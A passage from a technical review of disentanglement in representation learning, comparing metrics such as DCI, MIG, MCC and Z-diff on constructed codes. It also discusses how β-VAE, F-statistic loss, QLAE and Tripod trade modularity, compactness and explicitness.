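Consistency and restrictiveness differ from compactness and modularity, despite sounding similar, as a small generator shows. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent coin flips, and let the disc's size be z₁ XOR z₂ and its colour z₂. Flipping z₁ changes only the size, so z₁ is restricted to size. It is not consistent with size, because flipping z₂ also changes the size. The latent z₂ is consistent with colour but not restricted to it, because flipping z₂ changes the size too.

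Latent 2 is perfectly modular because it copies colour exactly, but it is not restricted to colour, so modularity does not imply restrictiveness. Latent 1 is restricted to size but equals size XOR colour. It depends on both factors and by itself carries no information about either, so restrictiveness implies neither modularity nor a compact code for size.

Consistency does not imply modularity either. Fixing the packed latent 4a + b fixes a, even though the latent also encodes b. Consistency is closer to compactness, and the two agree when the latents are independent and the code loses no information. They differ when factors are correlated. If most large discs are red, a code that copies size and colour into separate latents fails tests of modularity and compactness based on mutual information. It is still consistent and restricted, because redrawing the colour latent with the size latent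 fixed never changes the size. Tests of consistency and restrictiveness therefore have an advantage on data with correlated factors.

Both definitions extend to sets of factors. A set of latents is consistent with its factors exactly when the remaining latents are restricted to theirs, since both conditions mean that the first set of factors does not depend on the remaining latents. If latents are consistent for size and shape together, and also for shape and colour together, they are consistent for shape alone. Every latent is consistent with its own factor exactly when every latent is restricted to its own factor. The rules for combining sets assume that one can move between combinations of latent values by changing one group at a time. When every latent meets both conditions, and the generator is invertible and reproduces the data distribution, each factor is an invertible function of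 its own latent, as in the scrambled code.

The paper defines a parallel pair for encoders, in which the experimenter fixes a factor, varies the others and watches the latent. Encoder consistency requires the latent to stay still, which is the exact definition of modularity for that latent. The word "consistency" thus refers to a condition close to compactness for a generator and to modularity for an encoder, and readers need to check which is meant. The encoder version is convenient to test, because it needs only pairs of images that share a factor, without labels for the factor's value. The score is

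$$\tilde c_i = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared change in latent } i \text{ between images that share factor } i}{\text{mean squared change in latent } i \text{ between random images}}$$

In 2019 the paper's researchers found a strong correlation between the encoder scores for the two properties across 864 models trained on Shapes3D, even though training had targeted only one property at a time and neither implies the other. They attributed the correlation to the models' inductive bias, the preferences built into their design and training, but could not explain it further. They suspected that it had misled earlier researchers into thinking that labels for one factor, which guarantee only consistency, were enough to disentangle that factor. They also found exceptions in a public collection of trained models. One model had a latent that determined the object's colour but also changed its type,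 and another had a latent that changed only the object's colour, but to different colours depending on the other factors.

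## Whether the scores measure the criteria separately

Across the 864 models trained on Shapes3D, two properties were positively correlated even though neither implies the other. Two scores can also be positively correlated because one of them is affected by more than the criterion it is meant to measure. We can't distinguish these cases from a trained model's scores, because nobody knows how modular or compact its code actually is.

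Researchers test scores on codes they build by hand. They draw factor values at random and compute the latents from them with a formula they choose, without images or a neural network. This way, they know in advance what the scores should be, and training cannot cause a wrong score.

### Rankings of trained models

Earlier comparisons on trained models had already raised doubts. In 2019 Locatello and colleagues compared six metrics in a large study of unsupervised disentanglement. According to Carbonneau and colleagues' summary, five of the metrics ranked models similarly on dSprites but agreed only mildly on more realistic datasets, and the sixth sometimes correlated negatively with the others.

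For their 2022 review, Carbonneau and colleagues imitated a practitioner who tunes a β-VAE by picking the settings with the best score. They combined six penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 100, with six code lengths, from 2 to 64 latents, which gave 36 models on each of two datasets, Cars3D and SmallNORB. They ranked the models with each metric and compared the rankings using Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Many of the correlations were weak and some were negative. Even two metrics for the same criterion could give different models the best score.

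Some disagreement between the scores is expected, since a more modular code need not be more compact. The study's design may have added to it, because the codes varied in length and DCI completeness depends on the number of latents. The correlations had broadly the same signs on both datasets, so the disagreement was not just noise.

### Noise in a perfect code

In their first constructed test, Carbonneau and colleagues started with a perfect code of eight factors in eight latents and gradually replaced it with noise:

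$$z = (1 - \alpha)\, v + \alpha\, n$$

Here v contains the factors, n is uniform noise, and α runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The test used 20,000 samples and was repeated with 100 random seeds. As α grows, informativeness should fall, but modularity and compactness should ideally stay high as long as any signal remains, because each latent still depends on only one factor.

When α = 1, the code is pure noise, so no factor affects any latent. The code is therefore perfectly modular by the strict definition, but Carbonneau and colleagues want it to score 0, which is a sensible convention for a score that people use to choose models.

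Most metrics scored close to 0 on pure noise, but DCI with a lasso probe scored above 0.3 for both modularity and compactness. The lasso penalty sets some weights to zero and leaves others slightly above it. DCI then converts the weights into shares, which hides how small they all are. If only one of a latent's eight weights is nonzero, that latent gets a perfect modularity score of 1, even if the weight is negligible. A lasso-based DCI score of 0.4 is therefore weak evidence of any structure.

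By contrast, the mutual information gap (MIG) fell as soon as noise appeared, even though the code was still compact, because the gap shrinks whenever a latent loses information. Probe-based scores were more robust, partly because probes learn to ignore noise, but the lasso fitted chance relations, which made DCI look more robust than it was.

### Mixing neighbouring factors

The second test keeps the information and spoils the separation. Each latent receives a growing share of the neighbouring factor:

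$$z_j = (1 - \alpha)\, v_j + \alpha\, v_{j-1}$$

The first latent takes its share from the last factor. Modularity and compactness should now fall steadily while explicitness stays high. Carbonneau and colleagues found that most probe-based and information-based scores behaved this way. Some of them reached 0 once a latent held two factors equally, so they could not distinguish a latent that mixes two factors from one that mixes all eight. The DCI formula can distinguish them because it gives 0.67 to a latent with two equal shares out of eight, and 0 only when all eight are equal.

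The worst result came from Z-diff, the metric introduced with the β-VAE. Z-diff takes pairs of samples that share the value of one factor, averages the absolute differences between their codes, and trains a linear classifier to predict the shared factor from these averages. It gave a perfect score even at α = 0.5, where every latent is an equal mixture of two factors, because each factor still affects its own pair of latents and the classifier can learn which pair goes with which factor. Z-diff therefore tests whether each factor affects the code in a recognisable way, which is a much weaker condition than modularity. A separate test in *Enriching Disentanglement* gave a similar score, 0.96, for a rotated code.

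The design has a small flaw at α = 0.5. With an even number of factors, the alternating sum of the latents (z₁ − z₂ + z₃ − …) is then always 0, so the eight latents carry only seven independent combinations of the factors. The best linear probe therefore has an R² of 7/8 for each factor instead of 1. At smaller values of α, the factors are fully recoverable.

When DCI uses a linear probe, its importance table contains the weights needed to *undo* the mixing. At α = 0.4, each latent contains only two factors, in shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and the DCI formula gives 0.68 for those shares. But to recover one factor exactly, a linear probe needs all eight latents, with weights that shrink by a third at each step, and the formula gives 0.16 for those weights. A penalty on the weights would change the second figure, but the gap helps explain why Joshi and colleagues found DCI disentanglement close to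 0 for almost any linear mixing. The score is low when each latent is needed to recover many factors, even if it contains only a few.

### One factor in several latents

Carbonneau and colleagues then tested three codes, each with eight latents, that are perfectly modular but not compact. The first stores the sine and cosine of each of four angles. The second stores two copies of each of four factors, and the third stores four copies of each of two factors.

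| Score | Sine and cosine | Two copies | Four copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCI modularity, lasso | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DCI modularity, random forest | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ridgeway–Mozer modularity | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MIG-sup | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DCI compactness, lasso | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DCI compactness, random forest | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| MIG | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SAP | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DCI informativeness, lasso | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
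| DCI informativeness, random forest | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The forest-based compactness scores are close to the formula's predictions of 0.67 for a factor spread evenly over two of eight latents and 0.33 for one spread evenly over four. MIG is 0 in every column, so it cannot show how far a code is from compact. Anyone using MIG as a general disentanglement score would reject all three codes, although none of them mixes factors.

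The lasso-based score gives perfect compactness to all three. For the copies, the probe puts all its weight on one latent. When the copies are exact, this outcome depends on the fitting algorithm, because the penalty is the same whether the probe uses one copy fully or two at half weight. Carbonneau and colleagues, however, attribute it to the penalty. For the angles, the cosine has no linear relation to θ over a full circle, so the probe drops it and the factor appears to be encoded in a single latent.

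SAP gives different scores to the first two codes, even though both use two latents for every factor. Its gap of 0.6 for the angles arises only because a straight line fits the sine and not the cosine, so it isn't evidence of moderate compactness.

### What the probe changes

The probe affects the scores of trained models in the same way. In 2018, Eastwood and Williams scored their four teapot models with both a lasso and a random forest. Lower is better for the error in the last column.

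| Model | Probe | Disentanglement | Completeness | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Lasso | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| VAE | Lasso | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| β-VAE | Lasso | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| InfoGAN | Lasso | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| PCA | Forest | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| VAE | Forest | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE | Forest | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | Forest | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

Principal component analysis (PCA), a classical linear method of compressing data, has the lowest disentanglement and completeness with both probes, and InfoGAN has the highest. The VAE and the β-VAE fall between them, in an order that depends on the probe. With the lasso, the VAE has slightly higher disentanglement and completeness than the β-VAE, but also slightly higher error. With the forest, all three comparisons reverse.

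Switching from the lasso to the forest raises the VAE's disentanglement score by 0.19, more than the gap between the VAE and InfoGAN with either probe. A paper that compares its own forest-based score with another paper's lasso-based score could therefore report progress where there is none.

Carbonneau and colleagues also constructed a test with nonlinear relations between factors and latents. They passed each factor through a curve that always rose, so the code stayed perfectly modular and compact even as they bent the curve more sharply. DCI's lasso-based modularity and compactness scores remained accurate, but its lasso-based informativeness score fell. Many information-based scores also fell, because most samples landed in the middle bins as the curve bent.

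### Matching one latent to each factor

Research on identifiability relies on a different score. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA. Of these, 25 used the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), nine used R² and two used DCI. MCC pairs each factor with a different latent, choosing the pairs that give the highest average correlation:

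$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{M} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \big| \text{corr}(v_i, z_{\pi(i)}) \big|$$

Here π assigns a latent to each factor. If a code has as many latents as factors, an MCC of 1 means that every latent is a linear function of its assigned factor. If the factors are also independent, the code meets all three criteria. A lower MCC does not show which criterion failed. When a code has more latents than factors, an MCC of 1 does not guarantee modularity or compactness, because the formula leaves out unmatched latents. For example, with factors a and b, the code (a, b, a + b) has an MCC of 1 but is neither modular nor compact.

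MCC can also be high when latents mix factors. Suppose size and colour are independent and on the same scale, and the disc code stores size plus half of colour in latent 1 and colour plus half of size in latent 2. MCC is then 0.89, while DCI disentanglement, with an unpenalised linear probe, is 0.08. Both scores are correct by their own formulas, but a reader would draw opposite conclusions from them about how well the code separates the factors.

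Correlated factors make the leniency worse. Joshi and colleagues derived a formula for codes of this kind. If each latent adds a fraction ε of the other factor and the factors have a correlation of ρ, the correlation between a factor and its latent is

$$r(\rho) = \frac{1 + \varepsilon\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \varepsilon^2 + 2\varepsilon\rho}}$$

With a mixing weight of ε = 0.5, the MCC of a mixed code rises from 0.89 when the factors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) to 0.99 when their correlation is ρ = 0.9, although the encoder has not changed. In experiments, mixed codes reached an MCC of 0.97 for this reason. R² stayed stable when the factors were correlated, but it does not distinguish a mixed code from a separated one, because a linear probe undoes the mixing.

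### Codes with many more latents than factors

Joshi and colleagues also varied the number of latents per factor, usually with five factors and 1,000 samples. In one family of codes, every latent was a different weighted sum of the factors. As the number of latents per factor rose from 1.5 to 10, DCI disentanglement for these codes rose from about 0.42 to about 0.80, although the latents were no better separated.

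They give no detailed mechanism for this increase. Plausibly, a few of the 50 random mixtures each happen to consist mostly of one factor. A probe that tends to use few inputs will rely on those, and DCI gives little weight to latents the probe barely uses. The score would then reflect the best-separated latents rather than the whole code.

MCC made the opposite error on a second family of codes, in which each factor had its own group of latents. With two latents per factor, the latents were a sine and a cosine of the factor. With more, each latent covered one interval of the factor's range. The codes were perfectly modular and every factor was recoverable, but MCC fell from about 0.85 with two latents per factor to about 0.65 with ten, because no single latent correlated strongly with the whole factor. DCI disentanglement stayed near 1.

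At ten latents per factor, the mixed code had a DCI disentanglement of 0.80, while the perfectly separated code had an MCC of 0.65. MCC is a poor score for codes in which a factor may occupy several latents, because it treats a lack of compactness as a failure to recover the factor. DCI works well for such codes but gives mixed codes with many latents too high a score. Joshi and colleagues found that the main metrics still distinguished mixed codes from unmixed ones when there were 20 factors and only two latents for each.

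The preprint describes R² as robust to extra latents in the caption of its opening figure, but marks it as failing on this property in its summary table. The table fits the results better, because R² dropped sharply on a code with extra nonlinear latents.

### High scores from random codes

A random code independent of the factors should score about 0, but with few samples, some latents will correlate with some factors by chance. MCC uses the largest of these correlations, so chance inflates it more than it would inflate an average over all pairs. Joshi and colleagues recorded an MCC of 0.83 for random codes with half as many latents as samples. R² stayed near 0 because they tested the probe on held-out samples. DCI disentanglement rose moderately.

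They estimate that for d latents and n samples, with many more latents than factors, the expected MCC of a random code is at least about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln d}{n}}$$

They conclude that the ratio of latents to samples, d/n, determines the error, and they warn against using MCC when the ratio exceeds 0.1. Their formula does not support a rule based on this ratio. The values they list (0.21, 0.30, 0.48 and 0.68, for ratios of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1) all fit a code with ten latents, so only the sample size changes. With 1,000 latents and 2,000 samples, the ratio is still 0.5, but the formula gives 0.08 instead of 0.48. The error depends far more on the number of samples than on the number of latents, which enters the formula only through a logarithm.

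The measured scores were also well above the values given by the formula at high ratios, which Joshi and colleagues attribute to approximations that fail in small samples. Scoring a random code with the same number of latents and samples avoids relying on either the rule or the formula.

### Factors missing from the code or from the labels

A code can also omit factors. MCC stays at 1 when this happens, but Joshi and colleagues give conflicting accounts of DCI disentanglement. In the caption of their preprint's first figure, they say the DCI score is perfect even when nine of ten factors are lost, and a proof in their appendix supports this. In the main text on dropped factors, they say the DCI score declines steadily and only MCC gives a false perfect score.

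The two accounts could both be right if they refer to different probes, and the preprint mentions both tree-based probes and the lasso. The proof assumes that a dropped factor has almost no importance anywhere in the table. That is true of a lasso with enough data, but trees still share out the full importance of a factor they cannot predict, as with the disc code that ignores colour. Suppose a code keeps k of M independent factors, and the trees spread the importance of each dropped factor evenly over the k latents. The DCI formula then simplifies to

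$$D = \frac{k}{M} \log_M k$$

D falls steadily as the code keeps fewer factors, as the main text describes. With ten factors, D is 0.86 if the code keeps nine, 0.35 if it keeps five, and 0 if it keeps one.

The labels can also be incomplete. Carbonneau and colleagues kept a perfect code of eight factors and reduced the number of factors that were labelled. The code did not change, so the scores should not have changed. Most did not, but Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score and MIG-sup fell. Latents for unlabelled factors look like dead latents, which encode nothing, and neither score, as implemented, discounts dead latents. This is a serious weakness in practice, since few real datasets label everything that varies.

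### Scores derived from definitions

In *Enriching Disentanglement*, Zhang and Sugiyama turn a logical definition into a score by replacing each part of the definition with a numerical counterpart. "Equals" becomes a distance, "and" becomes addition, "for all" becomes a maximum or an average, and "there exists" becomes a search for the smallest value. "Implies" becomes a subtraction in which negative results count as 0. A score of 0 guarantees that the definition holds. The reverse is also true, unless the definition contains "implies".

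For two factors a and b, modularity requires latent 1 to depend only on a and latent 2 only on b. One version of the score is

$$q = \operatorname{mean}_a \operatorname{var}_b\, z_1(a, b) + \operatorname{mean}_b \operatorname{var}_a\, z_2(a, b)$$

The score q measures how much each latent varies when one factor is held fixed and the other changes. Zhang and Sugiyama use a code that maps the factor pairs (a, b) = (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) to (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and (7, 8). Latent 1 is 1 or 3 when a is 0, and 5 or 7 when a is 1, so its variance is 1 in both cases. Latent 2 has a variance of 4 for each value of b, so q is 1 + 4 = 5. Computing q requires no probe or binning, and a network can use it directly as a training objective.

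The informativeness score measures how much closer together two codes are than the factor values they encode. If the score is 0, different factor values always have different codes. There is no corresponding score for compactness.

The guarantee covers only perfect scores. Zhang and Sugiyama compute e^(−q) to put the results on a scale from 0 to 1, and the choice between averages and maxima then has a large effect. The table shows some of the codes they tested.

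| Code | Modularity from variance | Modularity from largest distance | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Rotated | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Constant | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The variance version gives the entangled code 0.96, which a reader could easily mistake for near-perfect modularity. The units of the latents also affect the score. Dividing both latents in the worked example by 10 lowers q from 5 to 0.05 and raises the rescaled score from 0.007 to 0.95, although the code is just as mixed. These scores are therefore better suited to training, or to checking for exact modularity, than to comparing imperfect models.

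The constant code, which gives every input the same latents, is modular by definition but useless. Zhang and Sugiyama's scores give it perfect modularity and poor informativeness, whereas DCI gives it 0 for both, so their scores separate the two criteria more cleanly here. But their definition fixes in advance which latent belongs to which factor, so a code that stores the same factors in a different order fails it. This probably explains why a code they label "misalignment" gets 0.74 from the variance version and a perfect 1 from all three DCI scores. Anyone using these scores on a model trained without labels would first have to match its latents to factors.

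### Which scores to report

Carbonneau and colleagues recommend DCI with a random forest as the best all-round choice, with its scores reported separately. In their tests it handled noise, copies, nonlinear relations and unlabelled factors. It was by far the slowest metric, and without careful cross-validation the forest overfits, which inflates informativeness and lowers the other two scores. Given the later results on long mixed codes, the recommendation applies only to codes that are not much longer than the list of factors. A forest also does not measure explicitness, so a linear probe is needed as well.

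A reasonable minimum is therefore four scores.

| Property | Score | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity | DCI disentanglement with a forest, or InfoM | Compare with a mixed code of the same length |
| Compactness | DCI completeness with a forest, or InfoC | Use the same number of latents in every model |
| Explicitness | R² of a linear probe | Test on samples the probe has not seen |
| Informativeness | R² of a strong nonlinear probe | Test on samples the probe has not seen |

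MCC belongs in this list only when a paper claims to recover each factor in a single latent. The paper should then also report R², which shows whether a low MCC comes from mixing or from lost information. If R² is high and MCC is low, the latents contain the information but do not represent each factor in a single latent.

Every score needs a baseline from a random code with the same number of latents and samples, as Joshi and colleagues advise. In their tests, even MIG and the InfoMEC scores were above 0 on random codes. For codes with extra latents, they also recommend comparing them with codes that have exactly one latent per factor. A rotated copy of the model's own code would be another useful baseline. Rotation leaves the linear R² unchanged but normally mixes the factors, so a modularity score that barely falls after rotation gives little information about modularity.

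Carbonneau and colleagues also ask for separate results for each factor, because a model that fails on one factor can have the same average as a model that is mediocre on all of them. They recommend running each metric several times and reporting the standard deviation. In their tests on random mixtures, forest-based DCI scores from 10,000 samples typically differed by up to 0.03 from the scores on 100,000. In 2018, the β-VAE scored 0.01 lower than InfoGAN on forest-based disentanglement, which is a smaller difference than 0.03.

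## How training trades one criterion for another

Few training methods optimise modularity, compactness or explicitness directly, because that would require labels for every factor. Most penalise a quantity that can be measured without labels, such as how much information the code holds or how active its latents are, and scores on the three criteria rise or fall as a side effect.

### Charging for information

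The encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) gives each image a small cloud of possible codes instead of a single point, and the decoder rebuilds the image from a random point in the cloud. The β-VAE minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over latents for image x, and p(z) is a fixed bell-shaped distribution with independent latents. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as q(z|x) moves away from p(z), so it penalizes the encoder for storing information specific to the image. With β = 1, the model is an ordinary VAE.

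In 2018, Ridgeway and Mozer trained β-VAEs with several values of β on Sprites, a dataset of game character drawings (Reed et al., 2015). As β rose, modularity improved and explicitness worsened. They called this trade-off troubling and wrote that nobody had reported it before.

The likely mechanism follows from a decomposition that Chen and colleagues published in the same year. Averaged over all images, the charge has three parts:

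$$\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL} = I(x;z) + \mathrm{TC}(z) + \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big)$$

I(x;z) is the mutual information between the image and its code. TC(z), the *total correlation*, is zero only when the latents are independent. The last term depends on each latent's own distribution. Raising β increases the penalty on all three terms.

A linear model shows the effect of the information penalty. Suppose each factor has a variance of 1 and contributes a² to the variance of the image, measured in units of the decoder's noise. If the factors affect the image in separate directions, the best linear VAE stores each one with an R² of 1 − β/a², and drops it once β exceeds a². If a² is 10 for size and 2 for colour, a random sample from the encoder's distribution explains 90% of the variance in size and 50% in colour when β = 1, but 60% and 0% when β = 4. Factors that change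 few pixels therefore disappear first. A probe that reads only the mean of the encoder's distribution would not detect the added noise, and would lose colour only when the latent stopped encoding it.

The total correlation affects the separation of factors only indirectly. Let a and b be independent factors, each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let c be a single factor with four equally likely values.

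| Code | Total correlation (bits) | Modular | Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies: (a, a) | 1 | Yes | No |
| Rotated: (a + b, a − b) | 1 | No | No |
| Product: (a, ab) | 0 | No | No |
| Parts: the two binary digits of c | 0 | Yes | No |

The penalty discourages the copies and the rotation but does not penalise the product or the factor stored in parts. Hsu and colleagues describe it as essentially optimising compactness, which is accurate for copies but not for a factor stored in parts. The penalty could plausibly improve modularity, but this is not guaranteed.

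Later work confirmed only part of the trade-off. In 2022 Eastwood and colleagues compared a VAE with a β-VAE on two datasets, using three types of probe on each. The β-VAE had higher disentanglement and completeness in all six comparisons. On MPI3D-Real with neural-network probes, disentanglement rose from 0.15 to 0.46 and completeness from 0.14 to 0.41. Informativeness fell in four of the six comparisons, by at most 0.05, while explicitness rose in four. Many of these smaller changes are within the variation between training runs. The two results are compatible because losing information lowers Ridgeway and Mozer's explicitness score but need not lower Eastwood and colleagues' explicitness score.

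A moderate β may raise modularity and compactness without reducing explicitness. Hsu and colleagues tuned β for each of four datasets and kept only models that reconstructed the images almost perfectly. Compared with a plain autoencoder, the β-VAE raised modularity (InfoM) from 0.40 to 0.59 and compactness (InfoC) from 0.26 to 0.55, while linear explicitness (InfoE) stayed at 0.81. Their filter excluded the models in which a high β had destroyed information, so the study doesn't contradict the 2018 result.

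The β-TCVAE scored only 0.72 for explicitness in the same study, although it might be expected to avoid the information loss because it increases the penalty on total correlation alone. Hsu, Hamid and colleagues (2024) reran it with different networks in *Tripod* and got 0.77. On Shapes3D, its explicitness rose from 0.82 to 0.98, so much of the apparent loss of explicitness there came from the implementation.

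### Separating groups on a few latents

Ridgeway and Mozer's own method uses some supervision. For each training batch, an oracle picks a factor, such as hair, and groups the images by their value of that factor without naming it. The *F-statistic loss* then compares every pair of groups on every latent. With n₁ and n₂ images in the two groups, it computes

$$s = (n_1 + n_2 - 2)\, \frac{n_1 n_2\,(m_1 - m_2)^2}{(n_1 + n_2)\, W}$$

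m₁ and m₂ are the two groups' average values on the latent, and W is the sum of the squared differences between each image's value and its own group's average. The numerator grows with the distance between the groups, and the denominator grows with the spread within them. A standard statistical distribution converts s into Φ, the probability that two groups with the same true mean would look less separated than these do. The loss sums −ln Φ over the pairs of groups, counting only the latents that best separate each pair (two in the disentangling experiments).

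This favours modularity because the images in a hair group still differ in weapon, armour and everything else. If a latent that tracks hair also responds to weapon, the spread inside each group increases and s falls. With four images per group, weapons balanced within the groups, and both factors coded as −1 or 1, a latent equal to hair plus ε times weapon has an s of 6/ε². Φ is then 0.950 when the factors are mixed equally (ε = 1) and 0.997 when ε = 0.5. There is therefore little pressure to remove the remaining mixture once the groups are well separated. Ridgeway and Mozer count the rapidly vanishing gradient as an advantage because it indicates when to stop training.

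The triplet loss, a common alternative, compares distances between whole codes. Rotating the code leaves those distances unchanged, so the loss is the same whether each latent tracks one factor or the rotation has mixed several factors together. Given the same supervision, the F-statistic loss achieved higher modularity than the triplet loss and the similar histogram loss on both Sprites and the toy photographs of small NORB. It also had the highest explicitness on small NORB, while all three losses had close to the maximum explicitness on Sprites.

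It also beat the β-VAE on both criteria at every β tested, even with a weaker form of supervision in which the oracle reveals only whether two images match on all seven factors. Ridgeway and Mozer acknowledge that the comparison is not exactly fair, because the β-VAE receives no supervision. The tests against the triplet and histogram losses are better evidence for the design of the loss itself.

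Some of the gain probably comes from making the representation less compact. If a factor has only two values, there is one pair of groups to separate, and the loss is lowest when two latents both separate that pair, so both encode the same factor. Ridgeway and Mozer did not report compactness.

### Longer codes

The length of the code changes the scores even without a penalty. Eastwood and colleagues trained plain autoencoders with five different code lengths on MPI3D-Real, which has seven factors, and scored them with neural-network probes.

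| Latents | Informativeness | Explicitness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The shortest code, with five latents, has fewer latents than there are factors and loses information. Informativeness is almost complete at ten latents, but most of the rise in explicitness comes after that. The small dip in explicitness at seven latents does not necessarily mean that this code is harder to read than the one with five, because explicitness is measured relative to each code's own lowest error, and larger probes had less left to gain on the five-latent code.

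Most of the later increase comes from a much lower error with the linear probe. A linear probe has 501 parameters per numerical factor with 500 latents and 11 with ten latents, but the score counts both as the smallest probe in the series. So the longer code may be more explicit partly because its probe is more powerful. Wide layers of random features also allow an accurate linear readout, so the increase is not evidence that the longer autoencoders separated the factors better.

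The advantage of a longer code also depends on the type of probe. With neural-network probes, the 512 features of an image classifier had an explicitness of 0.82 on MPI3D-Real, against 0.71 for a VAE with ten latents. With a probe that passes the code through random wave functions before a linear readout, the classifier scored lower than the VAE, at 0.58 against 0.69. Raw pixels scored 0.82 with the neural-network probes but 0.44 with the random-wave probe.

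Compactness is harder to keep in a long code. With seven factors and 500 latents, a code can give each factor a single latent only if the other 493 carry no information about any factor, and a plain autoencoder's training objective does not reward leaving them unused. Eastwood and colleagues therefore report the size of the code as a separate score, so that readers can see how much larger a code was needed to increase explicitness.

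### Latents with a few allowed values

Latent quantization restricts what each latent can store. In QLAE, a 2023 model by Hsu and colleagues, the encoder computes a real number for each latent and then replaces it with the nearest of ten values learned separately for that latent. Training also applies unusually strong weight decay, a penalty on large network weights.

Hsu and colleagues suggest that reusing the same values across codes matters more for separating the factors than the total number of codes. A model with 14 latents, twice the number of factors in MPI3D, has 10¹⁴ possible codes for a dataset of at most about a million images, so the total number does not force the factors apart. Because each latent's ten values recur in a vast number of codes, a decoder with small weights does best when each value means the same thing wherever it appears. If a latent's third value means "red"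 in every code, the decoder has to learn it only once.

These are their scores averaged over four datasets:

| Model | InfoM | InfoC | InfoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| QLAE | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| QLAE, one list of values for all latents | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| QLAE without strong weight decay | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| VQ-VAE (64-number vectors as values) | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.81 |

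Quantization improved all three averages over the plain autoencoder. The ablations show that the separate lists and the weight decay both contribute to modularity. Adding quantization to a version of InfoGAN also raised modularity from 0.50 to 0.63, compactness from 0.29 to 0.47 and explicitness from 0.57 to 0.59.

On MPI3D, however, modularity rose from 0.37 to 0.61 while explicitness fell from 0.72 to 0.63. This dataset has two rotation factors with 40 values each, and a latent with ten values can carry at most log 10 / log 40, or 62%, of the information about either one. When the linear probe treats the 40 positions as labels, the explicitness score is lower unless the model spreads each rotation over several latents. The limit would hardly matter with linear regression, because ten evenly spaced values can explain 99% of the variance of 40.

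The number of latents also explains QLAE's compactness on Isaac3D, where its InfoC is 0.49. The dataset has nine factors, so the model has 18 latents. If all 18 are active and each factor occupies two of them equally, a perfectly modular code has an InfoC of 0.47. To become more compact, QLAE would have to deactivate its spare latents.

*Tripod*, the 2024 successor, combines three pressures. It fixes a grid of 12 evenly spaced values for each latent, penalises total correlation, and adds a *Hessian penalty*, which discourages one latent from changing how another affects the image. The Hessian H contains second derivatives of the decoder's output, and its entry H_jk measures this interaction between latents j and k. The original penalty adds up the squares of the entries with j ≠ k, but an autoencoder can reduce that sum simply by stretching its latents. Tripod instead uses

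$$\frac{\sum_{j \neq k} (H_{jk}\,\sigma_j \sigma_k)^2}{\sum_{j,k} (H_{jk}\,\sigma_j \sigma_k)^2}$$

where σ_j is the standard deviation of latent j. Stretching a latent no longer changes the result.

This correction matters for compactness because, under the original penalty, shrinking an unneeded latent towards zero increased the decoder's curvature, so training favoured keeping it active. A "naive" Tripod, with the original penalty and earlier versions of the other two parts, was hardly more compact than QLAE.

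| Model | InfoM | InfoC | InfoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE, rerun | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| QLAE, rerun | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Naive Tripod | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Tripod | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Tripod without the Hessian penalty | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| Tripod without the total-correlation penalty | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Tripod with 144 values per latent | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.92 |

The last row shows the clearest trade-off. Allowing each latent 144 values instead of 12 lowered average modularity by 0.22 and raised average explicitness by 0.02. Explicitness rose more on MPI3D, from 0.84 to 0.97. A latent with 144 values can represent all 40 values of a rotation, which is consistent with the explanation for QLAE's loss on that dataset. But average forest-based informativeness fell from 0.93 to 0.88, so the finer grid did not make the factors easier to recover for every probe.

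Removing either of the other penalties lowered both modularity and compactness but left explicitness almost unchanged. The total-correlation penalty therefore affected modularity as well as compactness, although its usual description suggests that it affects only compactness.

Tripod's lead over earlier work is smaller than it appears in the table. QLAE scored 0.76 for modularity in its original study and 0.68 in the rerun, which used a different network architecture. Hsu and colleagues also reported the checkpoint with the highest InfoM for every run in the 2024 experiments, a choice that favours modularity in all the rows. The ablations are more reliable because they share one set-up. The Hessian penalty makes each training step about 2.5 times as long.

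The benchmarks may also suit quantized models unusually well, because their factors, like the models' latents, take a limited number of values and their images contain almost no noise. The 2023 study acknowledges this and adds that its researchers do not understand why the method works so well. Neither study tested factors that vary continuously.

### Non-negative latents and energy limits

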